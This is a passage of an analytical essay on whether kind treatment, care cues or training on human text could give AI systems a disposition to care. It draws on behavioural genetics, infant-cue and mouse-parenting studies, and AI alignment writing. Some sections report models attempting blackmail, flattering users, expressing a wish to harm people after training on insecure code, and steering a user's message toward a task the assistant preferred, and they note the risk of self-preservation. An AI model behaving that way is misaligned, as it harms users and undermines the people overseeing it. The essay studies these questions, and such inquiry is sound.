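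The everyday expectation about AI starts from the belief that loving parents make children kind. Many behavioural geneticists doubt that ordinary differences in parenting do much to shape what people are like as adults. Stewart-Williams's *Fifty Years of Twin Studies* summarises an analysis of 2,748 publications covering more than 14 million twin pairs, and lists among its main findings that the childhood home has surprisingly little effect. Adoption studies often point the same way. Adopted children who grew up together hardly resemble each other in personality as adults, although they should if homes had a strong influence.

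Byrnes discusses a rule of thumb, based on this evidence, that what parents do generally has little or no effect on their children's adult personality, intelligence or mental health. He thinks the rule is largely true but needs large exceptions. It covers only the range of fairly common middle-class homes, and he thinks extreme abuse or neglect likely does lasting harm. It also doesn't cover child-rearing methods that almost no parents use, because studies of existing families include nobody raised that way. Parents do influence which religion or political party their children belong to, and the home matters more for traits measured during childhood.

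His most relevant point is that a treatment nearly every child receives can be very important without explaining any of the variation among children. Ordinary affection may be like this. If almost all the homes in a study provide enough of it, affection is a background condition too, and researchers will find that differences between homes explain little. They would be wrong to conclude from this that children don't need affection.

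In *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability*, Sasha Gusev, a leading critic of twin studies, makes the more technical point that twin studies count interactions between genes and the shared environment as heritability. Suppose, in the invented example, that genes determine whether someone has the machinery, and that fraternal twins are half as alike in this respect as identical twins. In the population of four equal groups, the usual formulas would then give a heritability of (625 + 100) / 825, or 88%, and leave 12% for the shared environment. They would attribute the whole interaction to genes, although it consists of kind homes helping only some of the people who grow up in them.

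Byrnes accepts that gene–environment interactions can happen in principle but doubts that they matter much in practice. He relies on a blogger who reports that nobody has found them on a large scale, and on an adoption study in which parents' biological and environmental influences on education simply added up. He admits he is not an expert, and findings about education may not apply to kindness.

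The psychologist Eric Turkheimer, whose book prompted Byrnes's essay, takes a position between them. He is sceptical of precise heritability figures, and in *Missing Heritability Revisited* he warns against treating heritability as a fixed biological quantity that researchers are gradually measuring more accurately. But he doesn't think bad methods could explain why identical twins are so alike.

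Gusev's objection is a good reason to distrust the exact percentages. It gives less support to the view that ordinary parenting has a large effect on most people, because such an effect would make children who grow up together more alike, and this would probably have shown up in adoption studies. Most likely, differences between ordinary loving homes have small average effects on adult character, while severe deprivation can have large ones. A small effect can still be worth having, and Byrnes gives the example of good parenting that makes a struggling child slightly more likely to hold down a job and stay out of prison.

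Parents and children can easily mistake the source of a lasting trait. A commenter on Byrnes's essay recalls that older children in the neighbourhood invented a story about a man who kidnapped children. The commenter supposes that most of the younger ones soon forgot it, but the commenter begged to move house and still noticed some anxiety from it as an adult. A child so easily frightened would probably have found something else to fear in another neighbourhood, though someone with this history might reasonably blame the story.

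### Variation within one species

Like other evidence from human families, these studies provide little evidence about how kind treatment would affect a system that shares no ancestors with us. Two versions of DRD4 are slightly different forms of one gene among about 20,000, and a child at high inherited risk of callousness still has a human brain that developed in a human womb.

A reader who forgets this could misread the adoption study. Praise seemed to make the most difference to toddlers with the greatest inherited risk of callousness, but those toddlers presumably responded because they already had whatever makes praise rewarding to a child. Only their risk was unusual, so the finding doesn't show that kind treatment can make up for missing machinery. Comparisons between species vary the machinery much more, although even fish are distantly related to us.

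Lewontin thought nobody could measure norms of reaction for complex human traits, because researchers can't raise the same genotype in many different environments. Developers of AI systems can do the equivalent by training identical copies of a network on different material, much as Clausen grew his cuttings in different gardens. It is less clear what in a network would correspond to genes. The resulting norm of reaction would describe that network over the range of training the developers tried. They would have to check whether it held for a larger model or one with a different design.

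## How care cues work in humans and other animals

The effects of cues are easier to test than the effects of upbringing. Researchers can show the same face or play the same cry to hundreds of people in an afternoon, but they can't repeat a child's upbringing with one detail changed. With animals, they can also keep the cue fixed and alter the brain that receives it. If the cue alone produced the response, altering the brain would not change it.

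### Infant faces

In 1943 the ethologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that certain features make a creature look cute and make people want to care for it. Kawaguchi and Waller (2024) translate his list from the German in *Lorenz’s classic ‘baby schema’*. The list includes a relatively large head, a domed forehead, large eyes set low in the skull, short thick limbs, a rounded body, soft elastic skin and chubby cheeks. Lorenz called this set of features the baby schema and thought it worked as an innate releaser, which is much the same as a trigger.

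Lorenz's famous drawing of the baby schema pairs a child with a man, but its other pairs are all adult animals, including a jerboa and a hare, a Pekinese and a hound, and a robin and a golden oriole. People find the first of each pair lovable and the second much less lovable, even though an adult robin doesn't need people to look after it. Later researchers found that babyish features make even cars look cuter. The response evidently depends on shape, regardless of whether anything needs care.

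Real babies differ in hair, eye colour and much else, so comparing cute babies with plainer ones can't isolate the effect of the baby schema. For *Baby Schema in Infant Faces Induces Cuteness Perception and Motivation for Caretaking*, Glocker, Langleben and colleagues (2009) instead edited photographs of 17 babies. They made two versions of each photograph, one with a rounder face, higher forehead, larger eyes and smaller nose and mouth, and one with the opposite changes. Both versions stayed within the range of ordinary infant faces. Students saw each picture for four seconds. One group of 62 rated how cute the baby was, and another of 44 rated how much they would like to take care of it.

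Ratings of cuteness and of the wish to give care both rose with the baby schema. Men and women found the babies about equally cute, but women wanted to look after the most babyish version more than the unedited one, while men did not. People may therefore find a baby equally cute but differ in how much that makes them want to care for it. However, only 19 men rated their wish to give care, and choosing a high rating takes no effort. The students also knew they would see each baby in several versions, which may have led them to look for differences.

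It is still unclear how much of this response is innate. Kawaguchi and Waller describe one study in which children already preferred infants to adults at ages seven to ten, and another in which girls began to prefer infants only at about 13 and boys at about 15. Babies aged three and a half months and six months looked longer at adults. Results from brain scans also conflict. One research group found that more babyish faces produced more activity in a reward area of the brain in young women without children, while another found no such difference in mothers.

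### Cries

*Evidence for a Caregiving Instinct* reports that the brains of adults who are not parents respond differently to infant and adult cries within 100 to 200 milliseconds. What people do next varies far more. Crying often brings a parent closer, but *Vasopressin Differentially Affects Handgrip Force of Expectant Fathers* notes that it is also unpleasant to hear and can trigger neglect, abuse and even infanticide.

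To study harsh reactions to crying without putting babies at risk, several teams have measured how hard adults squeeze a handle while they listen to cries, treating excessive force as a sign of a harsh reaction. *Child maltreatment affects fathers’ response to infant crying* reports that fathers who suffered more maltreatment as children tend to squeeze too hard. Hormones also seem to affect how hard fathers squeeze. In a study of the hormone vasopressin, 25 expectant fathers heard cries while looking at a face that represented either their own baby or an unknown one. They used more excessive force for their own baby when given a placebo, and more for the unknown baby when given vasopressin.

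*Fathers today* describes a similar experiment with oxytocin, a hormone involved in birth, milk production and social bonds. Oxytocin reduced excessive force in women without children, but only in those who had experienced little or no harsh discipline as children. The experiment had 42 participants, or roughly ten per group when divided by treatment and childhood discipline, so the result calls for as much caution as the DRD4 findings.

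Depression also changes how parents respond. In *Response to Infant Cry in Clinically Depressed and Non-Depressed Mothers*, depressed mothers did less for their crying babies and tended to respond only to higher-pitched cries. Depression may mask a mother's care, since a mother who gets up less often may love her baby as much as before.

### One named victim

Charities often show donors the name and photograph of one child who needs help. People tend to give more to one described person than to a group described by statistics, even when the need is the same. This is called the identifiable victim effect. But a description usually includes details such as the victim's age or sex, and donors may respond to those details rather than to the fact that the victim is a particular person.

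Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, therefore tested a version with no personal information. Students received $10 each, and half of them lost it by drawing a card. Those who kept their money could share it with one of the losers, whom they knew only by a number. Some drew the number before deciding how much to give, and gave $3.42 on average. Others decided first, knowing they would draw the number just afterwards, and gave $2.12. In a second experiment, people around Pittsburgh who had just earned $5 read an appeal to build a house for a poor family. They gave $2.93 on average if the letter said the charity had already chosen the family, and $2.33 if it said the charity had yet to choose one.

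Cohen's d (the difference between two group means divided by their standard deviation) is about 0.6 for the first experiment and 0.26 for the second. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) later compared giving to identified and statistical victims, and taught some donors that people give inconsistently to the two. Those donors gave less to the identified victim than other donors did, and no more to the statistical ones.

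Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov argued in 2005 that identifying victims increases giving only when there is a single victim. They asked Israeli students to imagine either one sick child or eight who needed an expensive drug. Some students received the children's names, ages and photographs, and others did not. Identification increased what students were willing to give to the single child but not to the group.

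Later evidence has made the effect look much smaller. A 2016 meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley pooled 41 results from 22 experiments and found a correlation of 0.05 between identification and giving, which is a d of about 0.10. At that size, a randomly chosen donor who saw an identified victim would give more than a randomly chosen donor who didn't only about 53% of the time. One of the pooled studies had 12,802 participants and found a correlation of 0.004. When Maier and colleagues corrected the pooled estimate for journals' preference for positive results, it fell to 0.002. They also repeated the experiment from *Sympathy and callousness* and found no effect, which FORRT's online atlas of replications lists as a failed replication.

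*Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) repeated Kogut and Ritov's experiment with 2,003 Americans and analysed the answers of 1,835. Participants imagined that they had just earned $5 and could give any whole number of dollars toward the drug. They offered about $3 in every condition. The study found no effect of identifying the victims, of having one victim rather than eight, or of combining the two, which had mattered in Israel.

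The design had some weaknesses. The money was imaginary, and many participants offered the full $5, so they couldn't show that they would have given more. The study also split its participants across eight conditions, leaving only about 460 people to compare one identified child with one unidentified child, with a margin of error of roughly ±0.18 in Cohen's d. The study is therefore good evidence against an effect as large as the original one, but it can't rule out a d of 0.10. The best reasons to doubt even that small effect are Maier and colleagues' corrected estimate and the near-zero results of the biggest studies.

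Participants offered less to children described as Russian than to children described as American (d = 0.24). They also reported less distress about the Russian children and felt less responsible for them. Nationality had a larger effect than a name and a photograph, which suggests that the response depended partly on how participants related to the victim.

Identifying a victim is thus an unreliable cue even in humans. It may increase giving slightly, or on average not at all, so a language model that gave far more to a named victim would be exaggerating the human tendency. The failed replications don't show that people are indifferent to suffering, since every participant read about at least one child who would die without help, and most were willing to pay. The need itself may have prompted them, but every condition included it, so this wasn't tested. The presence of need seems to have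 mattered more than the amount, because eight dying children drew no more money than one.

### Mice that ignore a crying pup

People who respond differently to a cry also vary in their genes, hormones, histories and moods, so it is hard to tell which of these explains their responses. Researchers can change these factors one at a time in laboratory mice.

A mouse pup that strays from the nest makes ultrasonic distress calls, and its mother follows them and carries it back. *Maternal experience alters brain-wide representation of infant cries* (2026) notes that the sound alone attracts her, even when it comes from a loudspeaker. Most females that have never had or lived with pups do not reliably fetch them, but they can learn to after a few days in a cage with a mother and her litter.

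Marlin, Mitre and colleagues (2015), in *Oxytocin enables maternal behaviour by balancing cortical inhibition*, housed virgin female mice with a mother and her pups and injected some with oxytocin and others with salt water. Within 12 hours, 20 of the 36 females given oxytocin had retrieved a pup, compared with 6 of the 27 given salt water. When the researchers put oxytocin into the left auditory cortex, which processes sound, 12 of 16 retrieved a pup, compared with 3 of 11. *Optopharmacological tools for precise spatiotemporal control of oxytocin signaling* (2023) describes a similar result with an oxytocin compound that becomes active only under light.

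Inexperienced virgin mice could hear, and neurons in their left auditory cortex responded to pure tones about as strongly as mothers' neurons did. But pup calls had little effect on the virgins' neurons, while the same calls made mothers' neurons fire strongly and with precise timing. When Marlin and colleagues paired the calls with oxytocin, the virgins' neurons began to respond more like mothers' neurons.

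A pup's call triggers care in an experienced mother mouse, but in a virgin with raised oxytocin it also helps to reshape the brain, so that later calls affect her differently. *Oxytocin neurons enable social transmission of maternal behaviour* (2021) suggests how this might happen without an oxytocin injection. Virgins' oxytocin-releasing cells did not respond directly to calls, but certain experiences of living with a mother activated them while abandoned pups were calling. The virgins' auditory cortex then responded more and more strongly to calls in the days before they first fetched a pup.

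Marlin and colleagues think that oxytocin receptors may be necessary for starting to retrieve pups but not for continuing. That would fit a structuring cause, which can disappear after it has had its effect, as an electrician can leave after wiring a thermostat. But the evidence that the receptors aren't needed for continuing is thin. When the researchers blocked them in eight experienced animals, the success rate fell from 96% to 80%. The drop was not statistically significant, but it might have been in a larger group.

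It is also unclear how much these experiments reveal about wanting to help. A clearer response to a pup's calls could help the listener find the pup without making the listener fonder of it, and the same improvement would help a hungry predator. The forum post *on oxytocin sensitive neurons in auditory cortex*, by someone looking for the sources of human social instincts, concludes that these neurons are probably not an important part of the answer.

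### Males that attack or tend pups

Virgin male laboratory mice usually attack pups, while fathers look after them. In *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behavior*, Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014) tested males at various times after mating. At 1 to 2 days and at 10 to 12 days, the males still attacked pups. At 17 to 20 days, just before their own pups would be born, none attacked and half cared for pups. By 25 to 27 days, all of them cared for pups.

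The researchers then disabled a gene that mice need for detecting pheromones, chemical signals from other animals. Virgin males without the working gene attacked far less, and many built nests, fetched pups and groomed them. Disabling the gene removed part of the cue as well as part of the machinery, because the males could no longer detect a pup's pheromones, though they could still see and touch it. *A holistic review of fatherhood in humans and non-human animals* (2026) mentions evidence that virgin males attack only when a pup's shape and pheromones are both present. It therefore seems that ordinary virgin males already have the machinery for care and that their response to pheromones masks it.

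In a more direct test, Wu and colleagues used a virus carrying a toxin gene to kill some of the cells that produce a signalling molecule called galanin in the medial preoptic area, a small region at the base of the brain. Virgin female mice that lost more than half of these cells largely stopped caring for pups, and many attacked them. Among males tested three weeks after mating, only 2 of the 14 that had lost more than half behaved as fathers, compared with 9 of 12 littermates that received the same virus but lacked the inserted gene that activates its toxin. Killing a similar share of a different type of cell in the same area did not affect parenting.

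They also made the galanin cells of six virgin males sensitive to light, and shone light into the brain whenever a male's nose touched a pup. The males attacked in 2 of 18 trials with the light on and in 18 of 19 with it off. The cue from the pup was the same each time, but whether the male bit or groomed it depended on the activity of one group of cells.

Even so, activating these cells in virgin males produced only one parental behaviour, grooming pups. It also made the males fight other males less, and killing the cells interfered with mating. A 2024 review, *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice*, describes two-way connections between the galanin cells and regions that relay pheromone signals or release oxytocin and vasopressin. Calling these cells the brain's source of care would repeat, at a smaller scale, the mistake of attributing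 the whole effect to one condition.

A separate set of neurons promotes attacks on pups. In *Urocortin-3 neurons in the mouse perifornical area promote infant-directed neglect and aggression* (2021), researchers silenced these neurons in virgin male mice. Fewer of the males attacked pups, and the effect lasted beyond the treatment, but they did not become more parental. An animal or AI system that has stopped doing harm has not necessarily started to care.

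### Two species of deer mouse

Wu and colleagues altered brains artificially, but evolution has also produced closely related species that respond differently to the same young. The oldfield mouse is monogamous, and fathers build nests, lick their pups and huddle over them as much as mothers. Males of its sister species, the deer mouse, mate with many females and do much less for their pups. The two species can interbreed in the laboratory.

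Bendesky, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *The genetic basis of parental care evolution in monogamous mice*, first checked whether oldfield pups demand more attention. They gave parents pups of the other species, and the parents generally treated them like their own, so the difference in care came from the parents.

The researchers then swapped newborns between the species, much as in a human adoption study, and waited until the fostered animals had pups themselves. Fostered animals mostly parented like others of their own species. In the two exceptions, fostering made animals less like their foster parents. Male deer mice raised by the more attentive oldfield parents licked and retrieved their own pups less than deer mice raised by deer mice.

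Some differences between groups of mice disappear under this kind of test. *Behavioral genetics and genomics* (2022) mentions that island and mainland deer mice differ greatly in aggression in the wild, but their offspring do not differ when researchers raise them in the same laboratory. Differences in parental care could also have disappeared in the laboratory.

Being raised by the other species made little difference to either species. Inherited mechanisms therefore mattered a great deal but showed little sign of interacting with upbringing, so the experiment does not show that good parenting works on one species and fails on the other. With 12 to 22 animals in each group, it could have missed a modest effect of upbringing. Every pup also had a functioning parent of one species or the other, so the results provide little evidence about the effects of neglect.

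To find the genes responsible, Bendesky and colleagues crossed deer mice with oldfield mice and measured how 769 second-generation hybrids treated their own pups. Twelve regions of the genome affected parenting. Some affected several kinds of care, and others only one, such as nest building. The region with the strongest effect on nests contained the gene for vasopressin, which was 2.8 times as active in the deer mouse, the species that builds poorer nests. When the researchers put vasopressin into the brains of oldfield parents, the parents built worse nests but licked, huddled and retrieved as before.

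A seemingly single tendency, such as being a good parent, can therefore have parts that vary separately. Testing only nest building would have misled the researchers about how the treated mice cared for their pups in other ways.

### Different machinery for similar care

Eight of the twelve regions had different effects in males and females. Bendesky and colleagues conclude that oldfield mothers and fathers reached similar levels of care by different genetic routes. If this can happen within one species, very different species may have even more ways of producing similar behaviour.

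Studies of monkeys and apes offer some support. Kawaguchi and Waller describe marmosets that learned to press a lever to see a model of a newborn marmoset, and chimpanzees that looked longer at infant faces than at adult ones. The chimpanzees looked at the infant faces much less when researchers removed their distinctive colouring, which suggests that colour matters to chimpanzees in a way it does not to humans. Nobody has properly tested whether the face shapes that humans find cute bring out care in other primates. Not all young animals have the features humans consider babyish. In one set of photographs, kittens had slightly smaller eyes relative to face width than adult cats.

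This variety counts against the view that care needs exactly the machinery found in human mothers. But mice, monkeys and humans inherited much of their parental circuitry from common ancestors, so they are better evidence of variations on one design than of separate designs. Burying beetles are a more independent case, because they feed begging larvae without a mammalian brain or hormone system. It is doubtful that beetles do this for the larvae's sake, and it may be doubtful that mice care for their pups' sake either.

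Natural selection shaped parental care in all these animals, so their example makes it only somewhat more plausible that training could give an AI system a tendency to help. It also gives little idea of what would trigger that tendency, because the cues differ even among species. Chimpanzees respond to a colouring that human babies lack, and a mouse pup's distress call is too high for a human parent to hear.

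## Whether training on human text passes on human care

Mammals evolved their response to the cries of their young over millions of years. If the inheritance claim is right, a language model could acquire something similar far more quickly, just by learning to predict what people have written.

### Three readings of the claim

The strongest claim is that a model trained on human text acquires a working equivalent of human care, meaning that it represents what is good or bad for someone and acts for that person's sake. A weaker claim is that it learns only which words usually follow which cues, such as condolences after news of a death. Or it may learn to portray characters who care, as a novelist does, along with characters who don't.

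Suppose a pharmacy asks an AI agent to clear a list of uncollected prescriptions. One entry shows that an elderly customer who lives alone hasn't picked up her insulin for three weeks. Nobody has asked for help, and the entry doesn't read like a plea.

A model with an equivalent of care should see the danger and alert a pharmacist, because it responds to the customer's welfare and not to the form of the message. A mimic of care, which has only learned which words follow which cues, would probably cancel the order with the rest, though it might reply warmly if the customer's daughter wrote in distress. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) gives some support to the view that models are mimics, since it found that they express empathy by reusing a template that people like. If the model is portraying a character, a few words in its instructions could determine whether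 it acts like a conscientious pharmacist, who would pick up the phone, or a hurried clerk, who might not.

The two readings also imply different effects of further training. Suppose the developers reward the agent for clearing lists quickly. If one mechanism produces all the ways the agent helps people, training that weakens it should make the agent less helpful in all of them. If the agent learned each response separately, the responses should change separately, so it might stop worrying about prescriptions but still comfort the bereaved.

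*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) treats an AI assistant as a character that the model portrays, and predicts that training the model to give an answer makes the character more like someone who would give that answer. (All three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.) Rewarding the agent for ignoring a diabetic customer could then make it callous about unrelated things, much as some models trained to write insecure code went on to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues compare this to raising children, because praise for bullying teaches a child to bully, whereas praise for playing a bully in the school play teaches the child to act. Similarly, if the agent's instructions explained that the customer was safely in hospital, skipping her prescription would not suggest a callous character.

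### The case for inheritance

Predicting text well requires some understanding of people. In one of Marks and colleagues' examples, a base model continues a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. In the model's continuation, David gives her a lukewarm reference. To predict this, the model has to represent what each of them wants and what Linda doesn't know.

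Stories about care are hard to predict in a similar way. Whether a woman gets up when a baby cries depends on whose baby it is, how tired she is and whether someone else is already there. A network can't store a separate answer for every combination, so training favours a more general mechanism that predicts what a person will do from their situation and the other person's need. If training builds such a mechanism, the text is a structuring cause of the model's later responses, because it arranged the network so that a plea for help leads to an offer of help.

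Marks and colleagues expect post-training to adapt the characters a network learned to portray in pretraining, because that is easier than learning to pursue goals from scratch. They compare this to evolution, which made arms, wings and flippers from the same forelimb bones.

It is unclear how kind a system trained on human text would be. In an online discussion of whether AIs would be even slightly nice to humans, one commenter reasoned that such a system would by default be roughly as kind as humans, who at least create nature reserves. Another pointed out that humans range from the Buddha to Stalin, and that a model able to imitate any human could behave like any of them under the right conditions.

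### The case against

Predicting a response doesn't require any motive to give it. A bookmaker can predict which horse will win without wanting it to. Knowing that kindness is good may not be enough to make a model act kindly either. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), all 24 models associated altruism with positive words, but the strength of the association didn't predict how often they chose the altruistic option.

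Training on prediction also doesn't favour kindness over cruelty. Suppose that in 100 similar stories an adult hears a child crying, and that the adult comforts the child in 90 of them and hits the child in 10. The network's penalty for each story is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave to what actually happened. If it gives comfort a probability of 90%, its average penalty is:

−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

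If the network gave comfort a probability of 99%, which is higher than its share of the stories, the average penalty would rise to about 0.68 bits, because the penalties on the ten cruel stories would be so large. Training would push that probability back towards 90%.

Text isn't a fair sample of human behaviour. Most parents who get up at three in the morning write nothing about it, and people who write about themselves have reasons to appear kind. A model may also learn people's mistaken beliefs about themselves. Early papers made the identifiable victim effect look larger than it now appears to be, and a model trained on them might reproduce the exaggerated version.

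Finally, post-training rewards behaviour such as finishing tasks and pleasing users. Networks trained only by reinforcement learning, with no human games to imitate, have learned to play chess and Go better than any human, so a system can pursue a goal skilfully without imitating people. Marks and colleagues accept that much more post-training could produce goals that don't belong to any humanlike character, but add that their account didn't seem to predict behaviour any less well during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. Even if training reuses a mechanism, though, that mechanism may no longer do its old job, just as a whale's flipper has the bones of an arm but can't pick anything up.

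These objections make the strongest reading doubtful for base models, which have learned to continue cruel stories as well as kind ones. Models may still inherit something from human text, but a base model is more like an author with many characters than a caring person. It is harder to say whether post-training can turn one of those characters into more than a character.

### The assistant as a written character

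In January 2023, Astral Codex Ten's *janus simulators* credited the writer nostalgebraist with the idea that ChatGPT was a language model playing a character called the Helpful, Harmless, and Honest Assistant. The same network could play Darth Vader. The model in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) gave away an average of 49.1% of its money when told to be a generous decision-maker and 22.1% when told to be a selfish one.

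nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, asked where the assistant's personality comes from. When developers first had a network predict the words of a helpful AI assistant, no such assistant existed, so the training text contained no examples of one. The developers' description was also very thin. Someone may be helpful out of affection, duty, fear or a wish to sell something, and a description that says only "helpful" doesn't settle which. The network had to fill in the rest from other writing about AI, and later from what people wrote about earlier chatbots. nostalgebraist worried that this writing includes a great many predictions that AI will turn against people. The suggested remedy was for developers to write a full character, whose helpfulness would follow from who he is.

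On this view, kind treatment could still matter. Marks and colleagues recommend generally treating the assistant as if it had moral status, whether or not it does. They reason that if the assistant believes people have mistreated it, the network may portray it as resentful, since a human might react that way. This partly supports the everyday expectation about raising a kind AI, but for a different reason. Kind treatment makes the assistant kinder only if the network has learned to predict that characters who are treated well will be kind. Clichés in the training text could matter as much as facts. If the network had been trained mostly on stories in which robots betray their trusting owners, an owner's trust might lead it to portray the assistant as treacherous.

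Kind (2025), in *Humans Are Voids Too*, replied that people also play characters, as when they change how they speak to suit their company. A commenter discussing a similar comparison argued that human characters grow around needs such as hunger, tiredness and loneliness, which language models don't have. These needs limit which characters people can adopt, since people tend to choose ones that help meet them. This is a real difference, but it isn't obvious that it makes humans more trustworthy, since need also leads many people to betray their friends.

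Another critic thought *the void* underestimated post-training, which in large amounts can create new mechanisms as well as select a character. nostalgebraist pointed to experiments in which developers trained a model on ordinary documents about its assistant, and the assistant began to behave as the documents described. This is good evidence that the network draws on its training text when it plays the assistant, but it doesn't rule out other influences on the assistant's behaviour.

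If something other than the AI's character has aims, a caring character may not be enough for safety. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the network is like the laws of physics in a simulated world, and only the characters have aims. At the other, it is like an actor with aims of its own, who could have Hamlet break off to demand higher pay for actors. They don't know where today's models fall. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a user's unfinished message about a coin toss and favoured the result that would give the assistant a task it preferred. The base model showed no such preference, so post-training had also affected how the model wrote the user's text.

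### Emotions without a settled character

A model may play a convincing character without having moral character. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) starts from research that found representations of emotion concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. Altering these representations changed how often the model tried blackmail or told users what they wanted to hear. Zare concludes that the representations help cause the model's behavior, but allows that a network could learn the relations among fear, anger, joy and shame from human text without having an emotional life.

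Zare, who works in psychology at Université Laval, argues that lasting emotional character, good or bad, has three further requirements:

- **Stakes of its own.** Some internal condition must matter to whether the system can keep working. A model can ignore a sentence saying that its battery is low, but a robot can't ignore a flat battery.
- **Continuity over time.** Past events must change how the system evaluates new ones. A chatbot that looks up a note about a user's past kindness has a record of it, which is less than gratitude.
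- **A model of itself.** The system must connect its history to values that persist when its instructions change.

Zare's requirements of continuity and a self-model seem relevant to whether a caring response will last. The case for requiring stakes is weaker, because care is for someone else's sake and it isn't clear why the one who cares must have something to lose. Zare intends the stakes condition to explain when an emotion belongs to an agent, and warns that a system with its own stakes could become dangerously self-preserving. Zare acknowledges that the paper argues for these conditions but doesn't demonstrate that they are necessary.

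Zare also argues that a model's persona seems to be an adjustable setting, not a commitment it maintains, because researchers can turn its personality traits up or down by changing its internal activity. But shining light on certain brain cells made virgin male mice groom pups instead of attacking them, and this doesn't show that mouse fathers have no lasting tendency to care for their young. Users can sometimes change a model's persona just by talking to it, which is more worrying.

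Zare proposes a better test, in which researchers would disturb a system's internal activity for a while, stop, and see whether it returned to its earlier behaviour in situations that didn't repeat the original prompt. They would compare it with a system that had behaved identically before the disturbance, but only because of its instructions. If both recovered in the same way, the test would not have distinguished a lasting disposition from obedience. Recovery also wouldn't prove that a disposition was good, since a cruel one might recover just as well.

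### What corresponds to genes

To apply the detached lever argument to inheritance from text, we have to decide what in an AI corresponds to a child's genes, and there are two plausible answers.

| In humans | If the design and learning rule are the genes | If the pretrained weights are the genes |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Engineers' choices | Pretraining on text |
| Upbringing | Pretraining and post-training | Post-training |
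| A momentary cue | The prompt | The prompt |

A network's design and learning rule contain almost nothing about care. A few hundred lines of code can define a language model, and none of them needs to mention infants or pain. If the design and learning rule correspond to genes, the training text is part of the environment, and nearly all the machinery that responds to cues must come from it. The lever argument is compatible with this, so it can't rule out such machinery in a model trained on human text.

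Even if children learn to care from their families, it doesn't follow that a network would learn to care from human text. A child's genes prepare them to become attached to whoever looks after them, but the learning rule only trains a network to predict the next word. The network could learn a great deal about love by reading about loving homes, but that would be a different process from growing up in one.

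If the pretrained weights play the role of genes, Yudkowsky's lever argument applies almost unchanged. Kind post-training or a kind prompt can bring out kindness only if the weights already contain something that responds to it, which they do if the inheritance claim is right.

Developers can test this by giving copies of the same weights different further training. In an experiment described in *Social Priors* (2026), copies trained on documents about users who exploit others later gave less to people than copies trained on documents about helpful users. These results show only how one set of weights responds to different training. To find out how much the pretraining text matters, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with weights pretrained on different text and see whether the same documents had a different effect.

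Comparing pretraining to evolution and post-training to upbringing is imperfect. Upbringing doesn't rewrite a child's genes, but post-training changes the same weights that pretraining set, so enough of it could erase whatever the model had inherited. Pretraining also rewards a network for correctly predicting that mothers feed their babies, whereas evolution selected for actually feeding them. A prehistoric mother who made the same prediction but didn't feed her babies would have left no descendants.

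### Care without copying

Care might also arise in an AI without being copied from anyone. In 2023 the writer Kaj Sotala proposed the preference fulfilment hypothesis, according to which a mind that can model other people already has most of what it needs to care about them.

In Sotala's account, two people who have to carry a table across a room usually know without speaking who should take which end, because each can imagine what the other would prefer. He suggests that caring about someone uses the same kind of simulation but adds a component that makes it rewarding when the simulated person gets what they want. He has no interest in collecting dolls, but he is pleased when a friend who does collect them finds a new one, because he can imagine her pleasure.

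An AI has to model people well to follow their instructions, so Sotala expects ordinary progress in AI to supply most of what an AI needs to care about people. He thinks the remaining step, giving it the motivation to care, may be fairly easy, since babies and trained animals seem to want to please others long before they understand them well. Developers could also leave out fear, envy and other motives that often stop humans from acting on their care.

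The weak point is the component that has to be added to understanding to produce care. In Sotala's account, a servant who hates his master has to model the master's wishes in order to avoid punishment. Hunters imagine what their prey will do so that they can kill it. Byrnes objected that early language models probably represented people's preferences much better than toddlers do. If so, understanding other people isn't what was missing. He also noted that the same reasoning would make it look easy to give an AI almost any goal. An advanced AI will understand the idea of not killing everyone, so by that reasoning it would need only a small addition to value it.

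Byrnes also raised the problem that the component might not last. Someone who watches the same horror film eight times may find it less frightening each time, because part of the brain learns that the monster is no threat. Similarly, a brain that felt pleasure at someone else's reward might learn that the reward was not its own, and the pleasure would fade unless something protected it.

Sotala granted that he didn't know what design and reward would produce care. He replied that language had also looked very complicated until large networks learned it from enough data, and that evolution may have found social feelings because they are easy to find. This is a reason to look for a design and reward that would produce care, but not to expect care to appear by default. Networks learned language because developers trained them to predict it, and training a network to predict people doesn't by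 itself reward it when things go well for those people.

Nate Soares argued in 2022 that niceness is unnatural, meaning that an AI is unlikely to develop anything like human niceness. Humans are kind because kindness helped their ancestors have more children, presumably by making it easier to form alliances. But an ancestor could also have gained allies by building a reputation for honesty or by being easy to read. Even creatures that share each other's goals can differ in important details, such as how long their patience lasts and how they deal with cheats.

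Soares also suspects that human empathy depends on a shortcut. Because other people's minds work much like ours, the brain may use the same machinery to model them as to model itself, so imagining someone's pain is somewhat painful. An AI that modelled humans with separate machinery could understand their pain without finding it painful to imagine. An AI that acquired some kindness also might not keep it. If it noticed that it was kind only to people it could see, it might decide to be kind to everyone or conclude that the whole tendency was a mistake.

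One commenter replied that engineers can copy the result of human evolution without repeating it, because whatever accidents shaped human kindness did so by shaping the brain, which researchers can study directly. The commenter also thought that an AI that already valued altruism, and approved of valuing it, would try to resolve its inner conflicts without giving altruism up. That seems right if the AI's approval is firm, but Soares was worried about kindness that is still partial when the AI begins to examine it.

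Another reader objected to the word "unnatural", since kindness has evolved often and reliably, and suggested "contingent" instead. If human kindness depends on accidents of history, an AI is unlikely to develop the same kind of kindness independently, which counts against Sotala. But human text records many of the results of those accidents, including whom people forgive, how long they stay patient and what they count as cheating. A network trained on that text could learn them without repeating the history that produced them. Soares's point about accidents therefore does little to weaken the inheritance claim, although his doubts about whether kindness would survive an AI's reflection apply equally to kindness learned from text.

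## How language models respond to the cues

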